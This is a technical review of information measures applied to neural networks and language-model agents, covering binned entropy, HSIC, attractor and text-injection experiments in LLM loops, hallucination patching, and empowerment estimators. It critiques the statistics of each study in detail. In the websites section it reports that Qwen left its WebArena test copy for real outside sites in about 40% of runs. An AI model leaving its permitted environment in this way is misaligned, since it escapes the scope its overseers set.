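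By direct calculation, 10 independent neurons that are equally likely to output 0 or 1 have an entropy of 10 bits, and the estimate from 1,000 samples averages about 9.2. With 20 such neurons, the true entropy is 20 bits but the estimate is still about 10, because nearly every sample is different. (Unlike most count-based estimates of mutual information, this one is too low, because the input determines the layer completely and the estimate is therefore just an entropy.)

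Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that 10,000 samples are enough for about ten binary neurons. They argue that earlier studies, including Lorenzen and colleagues', used far too few. Eight neurons with 8 bits each have about $10^{19}$ possible states, which would require about $10^{35}$ samples by Nothnagel and Geiger's rule. This criticism seems right for the handwritten digits, which are a small sample of all possible digits. It does not apply to the 12-bit inputs, since Lorenzen and colleagues used all of them.

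Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks on four datasets and restricted most of their measurements to layers of at most ten neurons. In a large majority of experiments, the information ended at least 25% below its maximum. In one digit classifier, it fell to slightly more than $\log_2 10$ (about 3.3 bits), which is consistent with the layer retaining little more than which of the ten digits was in the input.

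The relationship between the information a network kept and its accuracy varied by task and network. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.76, where networks that kept less information were more accurate, to 0.86, where they were less accurate. One reason is that the information a network loses may be either irrelevant to the task or needed for it.

In the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information was highest at the start of training, whereas binned estimates for ordinary networks usually rise at first. They suggest the initial rise occurs because small initial weights put an ordinary network's activations into only a few bins. The first row of the table above shows the same effect.

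### What binned values describe

Geiger argues that binned estimates are still useful as descriptions of geometry. They tend to fall when a layer's activations shrink towards one point or gather into clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues found evidence for this in their noisy networks, where the entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the estimated mutual information. Researchers can therefore use binned values to follow how a layer changes during training, as long as they keep the bins the same and don't present the values as mutual information.

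A single value does not distinguish shrinking from clustering. In the table, the wide bins give 1 bit when the weight is 0.1 and all the outputs are small. They give the same value when the weight is 2 and the outputs form two tight groups. Geiger also warns that values from different estimators are not comparable, even when their plots have the same labels.

Binned values are least useful in wide layers. When Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in a digit classifier, almost every one of 10,000 images still had its own combination of binned values, in every layer and throughout training. Distances between activations were more informative. After one pass through the training data, activations in the last two layers were already closer together for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. Measuring these distances directly makes sense for questions about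 clustering.

### Kernel scores in language models

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports that the information a language model's activations hold about the correct answer peaks at certain "thinking tokens", such as "Wait" and "Hmm". The values come from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence but is not an estimate of mutual information.

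The true mutual information may not peak at all. At every token, the model computes its activations from a context that includes the question. If different contexts always give different activations, the activations identify the question and therefore its correct answer, so their mutual information with the answer is at its maximum at every token. The arrangement of the activations can still change, which affects how easily a later layer or a simple classifier can extract the answer.

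HSIC is sensitive to this arrangement. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are, and is high when examples with similar activations also tend to have similar answers:

$$\text{HSIC}=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')\,l(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\,\mathbb{E}[l(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')\,l(y,y'')]$$

Here $k$ compares activations, $l$ compares answers, and the pairs $(x,y)$, $(x',y')$ and $(x'',y'')$ are independent examples. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, HSIC is zero only if activations and answers are independent.

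Suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability, and the activation takes one value for yes and another for no. The answer and the activation then share exactly 1 bit. Let $l$ be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. HSIC is 0.247 when the two activation values are $3\sigma$ apart and 0.011 when they are $0.3\sigma$ apart, a more than 20-fold difference, even though the mutual information is the same.

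HSIC can fall as mutual information rises. Suppose all answers are equally likely and each has its own activation, far from the others. Increasing the number of answers from two to 16, while keeping the activations just as far apart, raises the mutual information from 1 bit to 4 bits but lowers HSIC from 0.25 to 0.059.

Setting $\sigma$ from the typical distance between activations removes the effect of their overall scale, but not the effect of their arrangement. Geiger describes a similar problem with another kernel measure used on image classifiers. With a common rule for choosing the kernel width, that measure's values changed under linear transformations of the activations and depended on layer size.

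An experimenter can still use HSIC to test whether activations and answers are related, by comparing the score with scores for shuffled answers. If the questions and kernels are the same at every token, a peak in HSIC also indicates that the activations have become arranged more closely according to the answer. HSIC doesn't measure how many bits the model has gained, and theorems that relate mutual information to the probability of error don't apply to it. To find out whether the model relies on a thinking token, the experimenter has to intervene, for example by preventing the model from writing that token and checking whether the answers get worse.

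## Perturbation experiments on language-model loops and conversations

A language model becomes a dynamical system when someone feeds its output back to it as input. An experimenter can then look for attractors by reading the loop's output. In the simplest loops, a model rewrites or continues its own last reply, while in others two models reply to each other.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) summarize two observations that suggested such loops have attractors. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model paraphrases a text and then keeps paraphrasing the result, the text ends up alternating between two versions. Anthropic reported the other observation in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the document describing its tests of the model. When two copies of the model talked to each other, they moved from philosophy to mutual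 gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and Ko and Geiping say it occurs in more than 90% of such conversations.

If a system reaches the same ending from many openings, that is evidence of convergence, but an attractor must also draw the system back after a small disturbance. One proposed explanation of the bliss pattern is that each copy of the model responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed. That would move the conversation steadily in one direction even if it would not return to its ending after a disturbance.

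Most of the later experiments come from preprints and used small or inexpensive models, much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their percentages may not hold for current agents.

### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In self-play, two copies of one model argued opposite sides. In mixed play, the two sides were different models. A separate network turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so that what remained mostly reflected differences between models. They then compared the final replies, or endpoints, of eight models. (Claude Opus 4.5 debated for only ten turns, because of the cost.)

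The self-play debates started close together and moved apart over the turns, and each model's endpoints occupied their own region. To measure how distinct the regions were, Ko and Geiping defined a basin separation score:

$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $W(A)$ is the mean squared distance of model $A$'s endpoints from their average, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the mean squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and an endpoint of $B$. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

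However, the score can't be below 1. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average endpoints, then

$$d^2(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ always gives a score of at least 1. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. For each of these four, the nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints are much more tightly packed than theirs, which lowers the score. By the same formula, Nemotron's average endpoint is about 0.34 from Gemini Flash's average endpoint, while Nemotron's own endpoints are typically 0.61 from their average.

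The regions could still be distinct, because most of that scatter may lie in directions unrelated to the difference between the models. A direct test would be to train a classifier to identify the model from its endpoint on a topic the classifier hasn't seen. Ko and Geiping instead report silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when points are closer to their own group than to any other. In a two-dimensional projection, the score was 0.066 for grouping by model and −0.032 for grouping by topic. The grouping by model is weak, though unlikely to be due to chance.

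The models still moved into separate regions when both copies were neutral discussants instead of opponents. Ko and Geiping also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in comparable regions. Three runs are too few to show how reliable this is. If a debate had only a 37% chance of ending in a particular region, all three runs would still end there about one time in 20.

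### Why clustered endpoints do not show a basin

To show that a basin exists, an experimenter needs evidence that different runs converge or that a disturbed run comes back. Clustered endpoints are not enough. If several novelists each continued the same 20 opening sentences, their last pages would cluster by author because each has a style, even though nothing had pulled the stories towards those clusters.

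Ko and Geiping's figures on convergence are mixed. They compared how far apart each model's debates on different topics were at the beginning and at the end. The spread fell to 0.60 of its initial value for Gemini Flash, 0.63 for GPT-4o mini and 0.87 for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for four of them and 2.6 for Claude Opus. Ko and Geiping accept that the regions the debates reach are broad and that the debates don't collapse to a point. The debates were also still moving away from their opening topics, so many may not have settled by turn 20.

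Mixed play is closer to a disturbance, because it replaces one of the two copies with a different model. Across 17 pairings, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play endpoints had been. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano and about −1% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. Some habits also spread between models. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Haiku than in self-play.

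To find out which model moved more, Ko and Geiping calculated how far each model's endpoint had shifted along the line from its self-play endpoint to its partner's. The value is 0 if the endpoint did not move towards the partner's and 1 if it moved all the way. The averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

Some of this movement would appear even if the partner had no influence, so that a mixed debate was just another self-play debate with a different random seed. The first self-play endpoint is off-centre in a random direction, and a second one tends to be nearer the centre, which counts as movement towards the partner. If the random variance of each model's endpoint is half the squared distance between the two models' averages, the expected value without any influence is about 0.25. Random variation can't explain the whole ranking, because Gemini Flash's endpoints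 vary least and it still scored 0.54. Applying the formula to pairs of repeated self-play debates would show how much to subtract. Ko and Geiping did make a similar check on sideways movement, away from the line between the two models, and found that about 92% of it was no more than the ordinary variation between topics.

The new partner also stays until the end, so mixed play tests how a conversation responds to a permanent change. To test recovery, an experimenter could swap in a different model for a few turns, put the original back, and check whether the conversation returned to the course it would have taken without the swap.

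### Injecting text into a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, comes closest to measuring a basin for a language model. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini continues a text for 30 steps. Each step adds a reply of up to 120 tokens to the end, and the loop keeps only the most recent 12,000 characters. Partway through, Kaplanski injects a passage from a late stage of another run. The passage contains no deliberate instruction and reads like something the loop might have written.

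Kaplanski locates each run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of its text, reducing the embedding to ten dimensions and sorting all the runs into 12 clusters with K-means. The main experiment used 50 starting texts. Each text had four runs at every dose and four undisturbed runs for comparison, for a total of 1,800 runs. Doses ranged from 20 to 400 tokens, and smaller experiments used doses as low as 5.

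Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same starting text.

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Above the floor | Moved at injection and stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16 points | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28 points | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32 points | 16.0% |

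The third column subtracts the stochastic floor, the 34.7% of pairs of undisturbed runs from the same text that ended in different clusters. Kaplanski estimates that raw switching reaches 50% at a dose of about 40 tokens, but the injection has to add only about 15 points to the floor to reach that level. The 95% interval for that dose is wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts.

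Four runs from each of 50 texts make 300 pairs, but Kaplanski counts every pair in both directions and treats the result as 600 observations, so the floor's stated interval of 31% to 39% is too narrow. The floor also depends on the clusters. In an earlier experiment, off-topic passages gave raw switching rates of only 22% to 26%, below the floor of the main experiment, most likely because Kaplanski fits the clusters separately for each experiment. A floor from one experiment should therefore not be subtracted from a rate in another.

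Subtraction also understates how many runs the injection redirected. Suppose it redirects a fraction $f$ of runs, which then always end in a different cluster from the undisturbed run, and leaves the others alone. Those others still differ 34.7% of the time, so

$$0.67=f+(1-f)\times0.347$$

which gives $f\approx0.49$. On these assumptions, a difference of 32 points means that 400 tokens redirected about half the runs. The difference could never exceed 65 points, even if every run were redirected.

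### What counts as escape

A run can end in a different cluster for reasons other than the injection, so Kaplanski also counts runs that changed cluster immediately after the injection and did not come back. The strict count includes only those that end in the cluster they first moved to, while the looser count includes any that end outside their original cluster.

At 400 tokens, 69 of 200 runs (34.5%) changed cluster at the injection. At the end, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to a third and 13 had returned to their original cluster. The strict rate, which counts only the 32, is 16%. The looser rate, which also counts the 24, comes to 28% from these counts, but Kaplanski gives about 36%. That is more than the share of runs that changed cluster at all, so the 36% must come from a different set of runs or a different clustering.

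The strict rate at 400 tokens depends heavily on the choice of clusters. It is 10% with four clusters instead of 12, and 39.5% with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters from the data. It is 27% when only the final reply is used instead of the last 4,000 characters. Under all of these definitions, the rate stays below 50% at every dose up to 400 tokens, which makes it more credible that lasting escape was the exception in this loop. Lasting escape also needs a floor, because an undisturbed run might change cluster at the same step and stay away.

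The 13 runs that returned are the most important evidence on whether these clusters are basins. If the original cluster were a strong attractor, most of the 69 displaced runs should have drifted back, but fewer than one in five did. The loop seems to have inertia more than a restoring force, at least for runs that had moved this far. The counts don't give a basin share, because the other 131 runs stayed in their cluster at the injection but could have left it later.

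Kaplanski uses "attractor-like" only as a label for loops that pass at least three of four statistical tests. A stricter test checks whether a classifier can predict a run's final cluster from its state at step 10, on prompt families it hasn't seen. Only the continuation loop passed, with at least 70% accuracy. Accuracy was 34% in a dialogue loop where a "curious user" and a "helpful agent" took turns. The dialogue loop also had a raw switching rate of 62% after just five tokens of irrelevant text. Adding more irrelevant text had little further effect, so much of the 62% may be ordinary divergence between runs.

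### Memory and overwriting

The results changed a great deal when the loop kept its whole history. On the looser count, lasting escape reached 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75% to 80% by 1,500 tokens. Kaplanski attributes the difference to the shorter memory dropping the injected passage before the run ends.

The replies seem too short for this explanation, at about 600 characters each. If the injection comes at step 15, as it does in Kaplanski's plots of recovery after a disturbance, the 14 later replies add about 8,400 characters. A 400-token passage should then still be within the last 12,000 characters at the end, and only text from before the injection should have dropped out. The comparison is good evidence that the memory rule matters, but it is less clear why.

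Token count also doesn't fully measure a disturbance. A large dose made by repeating one passage gave a lasting-escape rate of 54% to 58%, compared with 74% to 79% for different passages of the same total length.

In other loops, each reply replaces the previous text instead of extending it. One of them paraphrases its text at every step, and another summarizes and negates it. An injected passage became the entire text of these loops, so the old state was gone before the model did anything. Nearly every injection therefore seemed to redirect them, even at the smallest doses, but this doesn't show whether a loop would return to its original basin after a perturbation.

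Kaplanski then showed the model the passage for one step without storing it as the new text. Switching fell to between 12% and 32%, and some of that may again be random divergence. Storing the passage had added 60 to 80 percentage points to switching in the replacing loops and 14 to 34 in the continuation loop. An agent that periodically replaces its notes with a summary could look fragile for the same reason if an experimenter writes the disturbance directly into them.

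### An effect that shrank in longer runs

With full history, the strict count, the share of runs that stayed in the cluster they first moved to, was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. Strangely, the larger injections seemed to have a less lasting effect than one of 1,500 tokens, even though about 96% of runs changed cluster at each of these doses.

Kaplanski first ruled out the joining of different passages as the cause of the dip, since repeating a single passage gave almost the same pattern (44%, 32% and 40%). About half of the dip came from the timing of the first measurement. Just after a large injection, the last 4,000 characters are mostly the injected passage, so the "new cluster" describes that passage rather than the model's writing. By the end, the model's own replies fill the window, and the run may leave that cluster without changing course.

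In the remaining check, the runs continued for another 50 steps with the cluster boundaries fixed. The dip shrank by 73%, from 14.3 percentage points at step 29 to 3.9 at step 79. The 95% interval at step 79 runs from a dip of 15.8 points to a rise of 6.8, so the dip may have disappeared. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, because this interval overlaps widely with the one at step 29, which runs from a dip of 3.4 points to one of 26.9.

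The rates in the longer runs also depend heavily on how the clusters are defined. With the original boundaries, between 46% and 53% of runs were in their first new cluster at step 79. Another analysis of the extended runs found 15% at all three doses, apparently because it used different boundaries. With a cutoff at 30 steps, the dip would have looked like a property of the loop's basins.

### Patching correct and wrong answers

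In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) perturbs a model's activations instead of its text. Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 61 prompts meant to elicit false statements and sampled 20 answers to each. For 27 prompts, at least two answers were correct and at least two were hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. For example, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes correctly wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes wrote Yangon.

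In the activation patching experiment, Akarlar took a correct run and a wrong run of the same prompt and copied the activations at one layer and one step from one run into the other. Copying from the wrong run into the correct one led to a wrong answer in up to 87.5% of trials. Copying in the other direction led to a correct answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

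These two rates are the best results from 28 layers, with only 24 trials at each. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16%, the best of 28 would still reach 33.3% more than half the time. Repeated measurements varied just as much. Patching layer 20 at the first step after the answers diverged gave a correction rate of 12.5%, 20.8% or 29.2% in different parts of the study. The corruption rate for this patch was 87.5% in one part and 58.3% in another.

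This variation also weakens the evidence that a correction has to last for several steps. Patching layer 20 corrected 12.5% of wrong runs when applied for one step and 33.3% when applied for four, but that difference is not much larger than the difference between repeats of the one-step patch. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

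The gap between the two averages is too large to be sampling noise, but it may have an explanation that doesn't involve a basin. Without any patch, new samples from the test prompts were correct 10.4% of the time. Across all 27 mixed prompts, about 13% of answers were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If the same holds for the eight prompts used for patching, the model answers these wrongly about 77% of the time without a patch. A patch that only made the model restart its answer would then give about 10% correct answers and 77% wrong ones, which is close to the observed 16% and 68.5%.

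Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% of new samples that were correct, but the relevant baseline is how often an answer goes wrong without a harmful patch. Copying activations from one correct run into another could measure this. The study includes the equivalent control for wrong runs, which produced a correct answer in 12.5% of trials.

The early divergence of correct and wrong runs doesn't require a basin either. Both runs start from the same prompt, so the model's predictions are identical until it samples the first token. After that, one text contains "Naypyidaw" and the other "Yangon", so the model continues from different inputs. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of this fork, not the fork itself.

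Under both explanations, wrong answers are more common than right ones for these prompts. The explanations differ on whether wrong answers are harder to change even when they are less common. Prompts that the model usually answers correctly could distinguish the two. The model named the capital of Kazakhstan correctly in 13 of 20 samples and incorrectly in four. If the asymmetry comes from how common each answer is, patching should correct a wrong answer to this question more easily than it corrupts a right one. If hallucinations are deeper attractors in general, the wrong answer should still be harder to dislodge.

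## Information measures applied to whole agents

Kaplanski's main experiment on a language-model loop took 1,800 runs. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) used two million runs to find out how much information a far simpler agent needs to survive. The whole experiment took about 8,000 hours of processor time, or 14 seconds per run.

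### A forager with a noisy sensor

The agent is a simulated forager that moves at constant speed around a square field with about 1,000 pieces of food. It burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when its tank is empty. It collects any food within a distance of 1 and can sense food within a distance of 4. When it senses food, the agent turns towards the food and keeps that heading until it collects something.

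The scrambling intervention is sensor noise. At noise level $\eta$, the forager's heading is off by a random angle of up to $180\eta$ degrees in either direction. At $\eta = 0$ it heads straight for the food, and at $\eta = 1$ its heading is independent of the food's location. Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability as the average lifetime.

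Small amounts of noise barely changed the foragers' lifetimes. Runs at these noise levels averaged about 750 time steps, 15 times as long as a full tank lasts without food. Lifetimes fell steeply once noise passed a threshold. For a forager that starts with half a tank and has a completely random heading, a formula that matched the simulations gives a lifetime of only about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts.

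The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that aims at food 4 units away collects it if it passes within 1 unit, so its aim can be off by about 14.5 degrees, or a noise level of 0.08. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold at six different speeds and with four search strategies.

A sensor that narrows the direction down to a fraction $\eta$ of the circle provides $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits per detection, so the information did not have to be estimated from samples. By this formula, the threshold is about 3.6 bits. A perfect sensor would provide infinitely many bits, but those beyond the first 3.6 hardly lengthen the forager's life.

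The heading rule causes part of the steep fall. A forager that misses its target keeps going straight and ignores any other food it could sense until it runs into some by accident. If it looked again at every step, it could correct its errors and would probably need fewer bits each time. The noise also acts at every detection, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of viability value uses a single scramble at the start. A single scramble would probably do this forager little harm, since its sensor would work again after its next meal.

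If each run were a ten-minute session with a language-model agent, two million runs would take 38 years of agent time. A week would be enough for 100 runs at each of ten noise levels. If the standard deviation of lifetimes is about equal to their mean, the mean lifetime at each noise level would have a standard error of about 10%. That is precise enough to detect a roughly 18-fold fall like the forager's, but not the slight decline along the plateau.

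The measure is also hard to apply to language-model agents because nobody has a formula for how many bits an agent loses when an experimenter corrupts a tenth of the words on a web page. The experimenter would have to estimate the values on the horizontal axis of the viability curve. Most of these agents also have no equivalent of starvation. An experimenter could use task success as the viability function, but Sowinski and colleagues value the measure partly because it doesn't need a goal supplied from outside.

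### Computing empowerment exactly

Jung and colleagues describe how to compute empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm when the transition probabilities are available. The algorithm starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence, it then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$ of the resulting distribution of outcomes from the average over all sequences. It multiplies the sequence's probability by $e^d$, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats until the information stops rising.

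For example, suppose an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information between actions and outcomes is only 0.056 nats. The last action has a probability of 0.01 and its outcome occurs 1% of the time, so its $e^d$ is 100 and its new weight is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The new weights of the other 99 also add up to 1. After rescaling, each outcome has a probability of one half, and the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. One update is enough here because the actions have deterministic outcomes, but random outcomes usually require more updates.

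Jung and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a simulated taxi in a 5 by 5 grid, which has 500 states and six actions. Over three steps, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. It was high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners, and it rose near a waiting passenger because picking someone up gives the taxi another way to change its surroundings.

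The algorithm compares every action sequence with every other, so the computation for each update grows with the square of the number of sequences. With six actions, looking three steps ahead takes about 47,000 comparisons, and looking ten steps ahead takes more than 3 quadrillion.

Continuous systems have no table of transition probabilities, so Jung and colleagues learn a model from observed transitions. They use Gaussian process regression, with a separate model for each combination of state variable and action, so a system with four variables and three actions needs 12 models. Each one predicts a bell curve for the variable's next value instead of a single number. The program draws sample outcomes from these curves and runs Blahut–Arimoto on them.

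To predict several steps ahead, they feed the average prediction for each step into the next and ignore its uncertainty. This makes outcomes look more distinct than they are, which should push the estimate up. They consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use.

A deterministic continuous system also needs added noise. Otherwise each of 27 action sequences would lead to a slightly different state, and the empowerment would be $\log_2 27$, or 4.75 bits, almost everywhere, even if the differences were too small to matter. The noise level determines which differences count, much as bin width did in the estimates for trained networks.

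### EELMA's two critics

A Gaussian distribution is not useful for predicting the contents of a web page. Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to estimate effective empowerment from transcripts. Each training example consists of an observation $o$, the action $a$ that followed, and an observation $o_*$ from a random number of steps later. A pretrained language model turns each text into an embedding, which a small network compresses to 32 numbers.

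EELMA then trains two critics, which share parts of their networks. The first scores how well a later observation fits the current one, and the second also takes the action into account. Both learn through InfoNCE to tell the true later observation from others in the batch. If training succeeds, the scores approximate

$$f_1\approx\log\frac{p(o_*\mid o)}{p(o_*)},\qquad f_2\approx\log\frac{p(o_*\mid o,a)}{p(o_*)}$$

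Subtracting the first from the second cancels $p(o_*)$ and leaves the logarithm of $p(o_*\mid o,a)/p(o_*\mid o)$, which measures how much the action changed the chance of that later observation. Averaging this logarithm over all examples gives the estimate.

Suppose a payment page makes up 5% of all later observations, 20% of those that follow a shopping-cart page, and 80% of those that follow the cart page and a click on "buy". The first critic should give $\log_2(0.20/0.05)=2$ bits and the second $\log_2(0.80/0.05)=4$ bits, so the click contributes 2 bits.

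The result is not a bound on effective empowerment, for two reasons. The first is that InfoNCE doesn't fix the level of the scores. If the second critic adds 1 nat to every score, the numerator and denominator of the InfoNCE fraction grow by the same factor, so the training loss stays the same, but the estimate rises by 1 nat. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method is accurate only if such shifts cancel on average. They expect the shifts to vanish with perfect training and unlimited comparison examples, but the loss doesn't penalize them.

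Subtracting the two InfoNCE values instead of the raw scores can fix the level, but the difference is still not a bound. Both values are lower bounds, and either may be further below its true value than the other. If the true values are 5 and 4 bits, the correct difference is 1 bit. Critics that reach 4.8 and 3.2 bits give a difference of 1.6, while critics that reach 4.2 and 3.9 give 0.3.

### Checks in a grid and a puzzle

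Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two text games small enough for direct calculation. In the first, GPT-4o mini moved around a 5 by 5 grid containing boxes, which it could push in one of the game's three versions. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with four disks on three rods, which has 81 states. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values.

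A rank correlation shows only that the states are in roughly the right order. The root-mean-square error was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the puzzle, where average empowerment was only about 0.295 bits.

The direct values are also inexact, because they are plug-in estimates from the transitions in the agents' transcripts. If a state has 100 visits, six possible actions and ten possible later states, the usual formula for the bias gives an overestimate of about 0.32 bits, more than the average empowerment in the puzzle. With 1,000 visits, the bias would be 0.03 bits. The comparison shows that EELMA can largely reproduce the direct values, but both may be wrong in states that the agents rarely visited.

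The harder test used paraphrased observations. A small language model rewrote each state in varied wording, such as "Peg B stands bare" for an empty rod. Counting then gave values much too low, 0.011 bits instead of 0.134 in the grid. Because a sentence that occurs only once is followed by only one action, counting finds no link between actions and outcomes.

EELMA's average in the grid barely changed, at 0.155 bits. The results for the Tower of Hanoi are contradictory. One comparison gives a typical error of 0.127 bits on paraphrased text, slightly better than on the original text. Another gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits against a direct value of 0.295. An average that is 0.27 bits too low implies a root mean square error of at least 0.27 bits over the same states. Song and colleagues describe the method as only partly robust to paraphrase in this puzzle, which fits the lower average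 better than the smaller error.

### Websites and customer service

Empowerment can't be calculated directly on realistic websites, so the test there is whether it rises with task success. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. They measured success by discounted reward, which counts an early success for more than a late one.

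The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, with no clear relationship on the shopping site. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Four models without ties can only produce rank correlations such as 1, 0.8 or 0.6, so the calculation must have included more points, presumably from training EELMA several times on the same transcripts. Repeated training shows how stable the estimator is but adds no new agents to the comparison.

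Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Even if the 16 points were independent, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were, had correlations of at most 0.16.

The choice of success measure also matters. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o mini completed 5 of 106, yet GPT-4o mini had slightly higher estimated empowerment (0.42 bits against 0.39).

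In about 40% of its runs on the same site, Qwen left the test copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Its empowerment was high because its actions led to many different pages, but visiting them didn't help with its tasks.

Something similar happened in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests by calling software tools. For airline requests, empowerment rose with size across three Qwen models, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did reward. Three models fall into a given order by chance one time in six. For retail requests, where the models completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, empowerment fell with size. The smaller models invented a variety of invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message. These actions determined what the agent saw next, so the high estimates may well have been accurate, but they did not reflect competence.

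A more promising use is to find the important actions within a run. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones −0.09 bits. The negative value must be an error, because the true average can't be below zero. The difference was still large enough for EELMA to pick out when the agent gained access, without anyone specifying that logging in was important.

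### Competent agents with no empowerment

A deterministic policy has zero effective empowerment however capable it is, as the corridor agent with its held bit showed. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which is always correct. An agent that always takes the correct door scores 0 bits, one that takes it 90% of the time scores 0.47 bits, and one that flips a coin scores 1 bit, so effective empowerment ranks the three in reverse order of performance.

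EELMA avoids this by giving agents many goals and leaving the goals out of its calculation. A perfect Tower of Hanoi solver then makes different moves from the same arrangement of disks, depending on where it has to move them, so its empowerment is positive. If the goal counted as part of the state, the same solver would score zero. To compare two agents fairly, both must therefore be given the same mix of goals, and an agent with one fixed goal of its own could score zero while pursuing it effectively.

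Song and colleagues' theoretical argument adapts a theorem by Myers and colleagues in which empowerment sets a minimum for an agent's average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it favours actions in proportion to the exponential of their expected reward. Under these assumptions, high empowerment implies high reward, but we can't infer anything about reward from zero empowerment. The coin-flipping agent isn't a counterexample because it ignores rewards, which violates the third assumption. But an experimenter who has only transcripts can't easily check whether an agent satisfies that assumption.

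Most agents in these tests failed most of their tasks. More capable agents may choose more consistently, which would lower the entropy of their actions and so their maximum possible score. The positive correlation might therefore weaken or reverse among such agents.

### Information flow between agents

When several language-model agents work together, mutual information between one agent's messages and another's actions doesn't show whether the first agent influenced the second, because both usually start from the same instructions. Suppose each run uses one of 16 tasks, chosen at random, and each agent's first message reveals the task. Any two agents' first messages then have 4 bits of mutual information, even if neither agent reads the other's messages.

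Walker and Newhall's method of exchanging whole runs can correct for this if the experimenter exchanges only runs of the same task. The exchanged pairs then still share the 4 bits from the instructions, so any additional information the real pairs share must come from something that happened within the run. Exchanging runs of different tasks would remove the 4 bits from the baseline and make them look like communication.

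An excess could still come from something both agents saw, such as a file that a third agent had edited. Testing many links also produces false positives. Ten agents have 90 directed links, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce four or five false links on average if there were no real ones. When two agents influence a third only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example, tests on pairs may miss the influence. The most direct test is to replace one agent's message with a message from another run of the same task and see whether the recipient acts differently.

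### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that, unlike those so far, refers to an agent's goals. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a particular goal improves the prediction.

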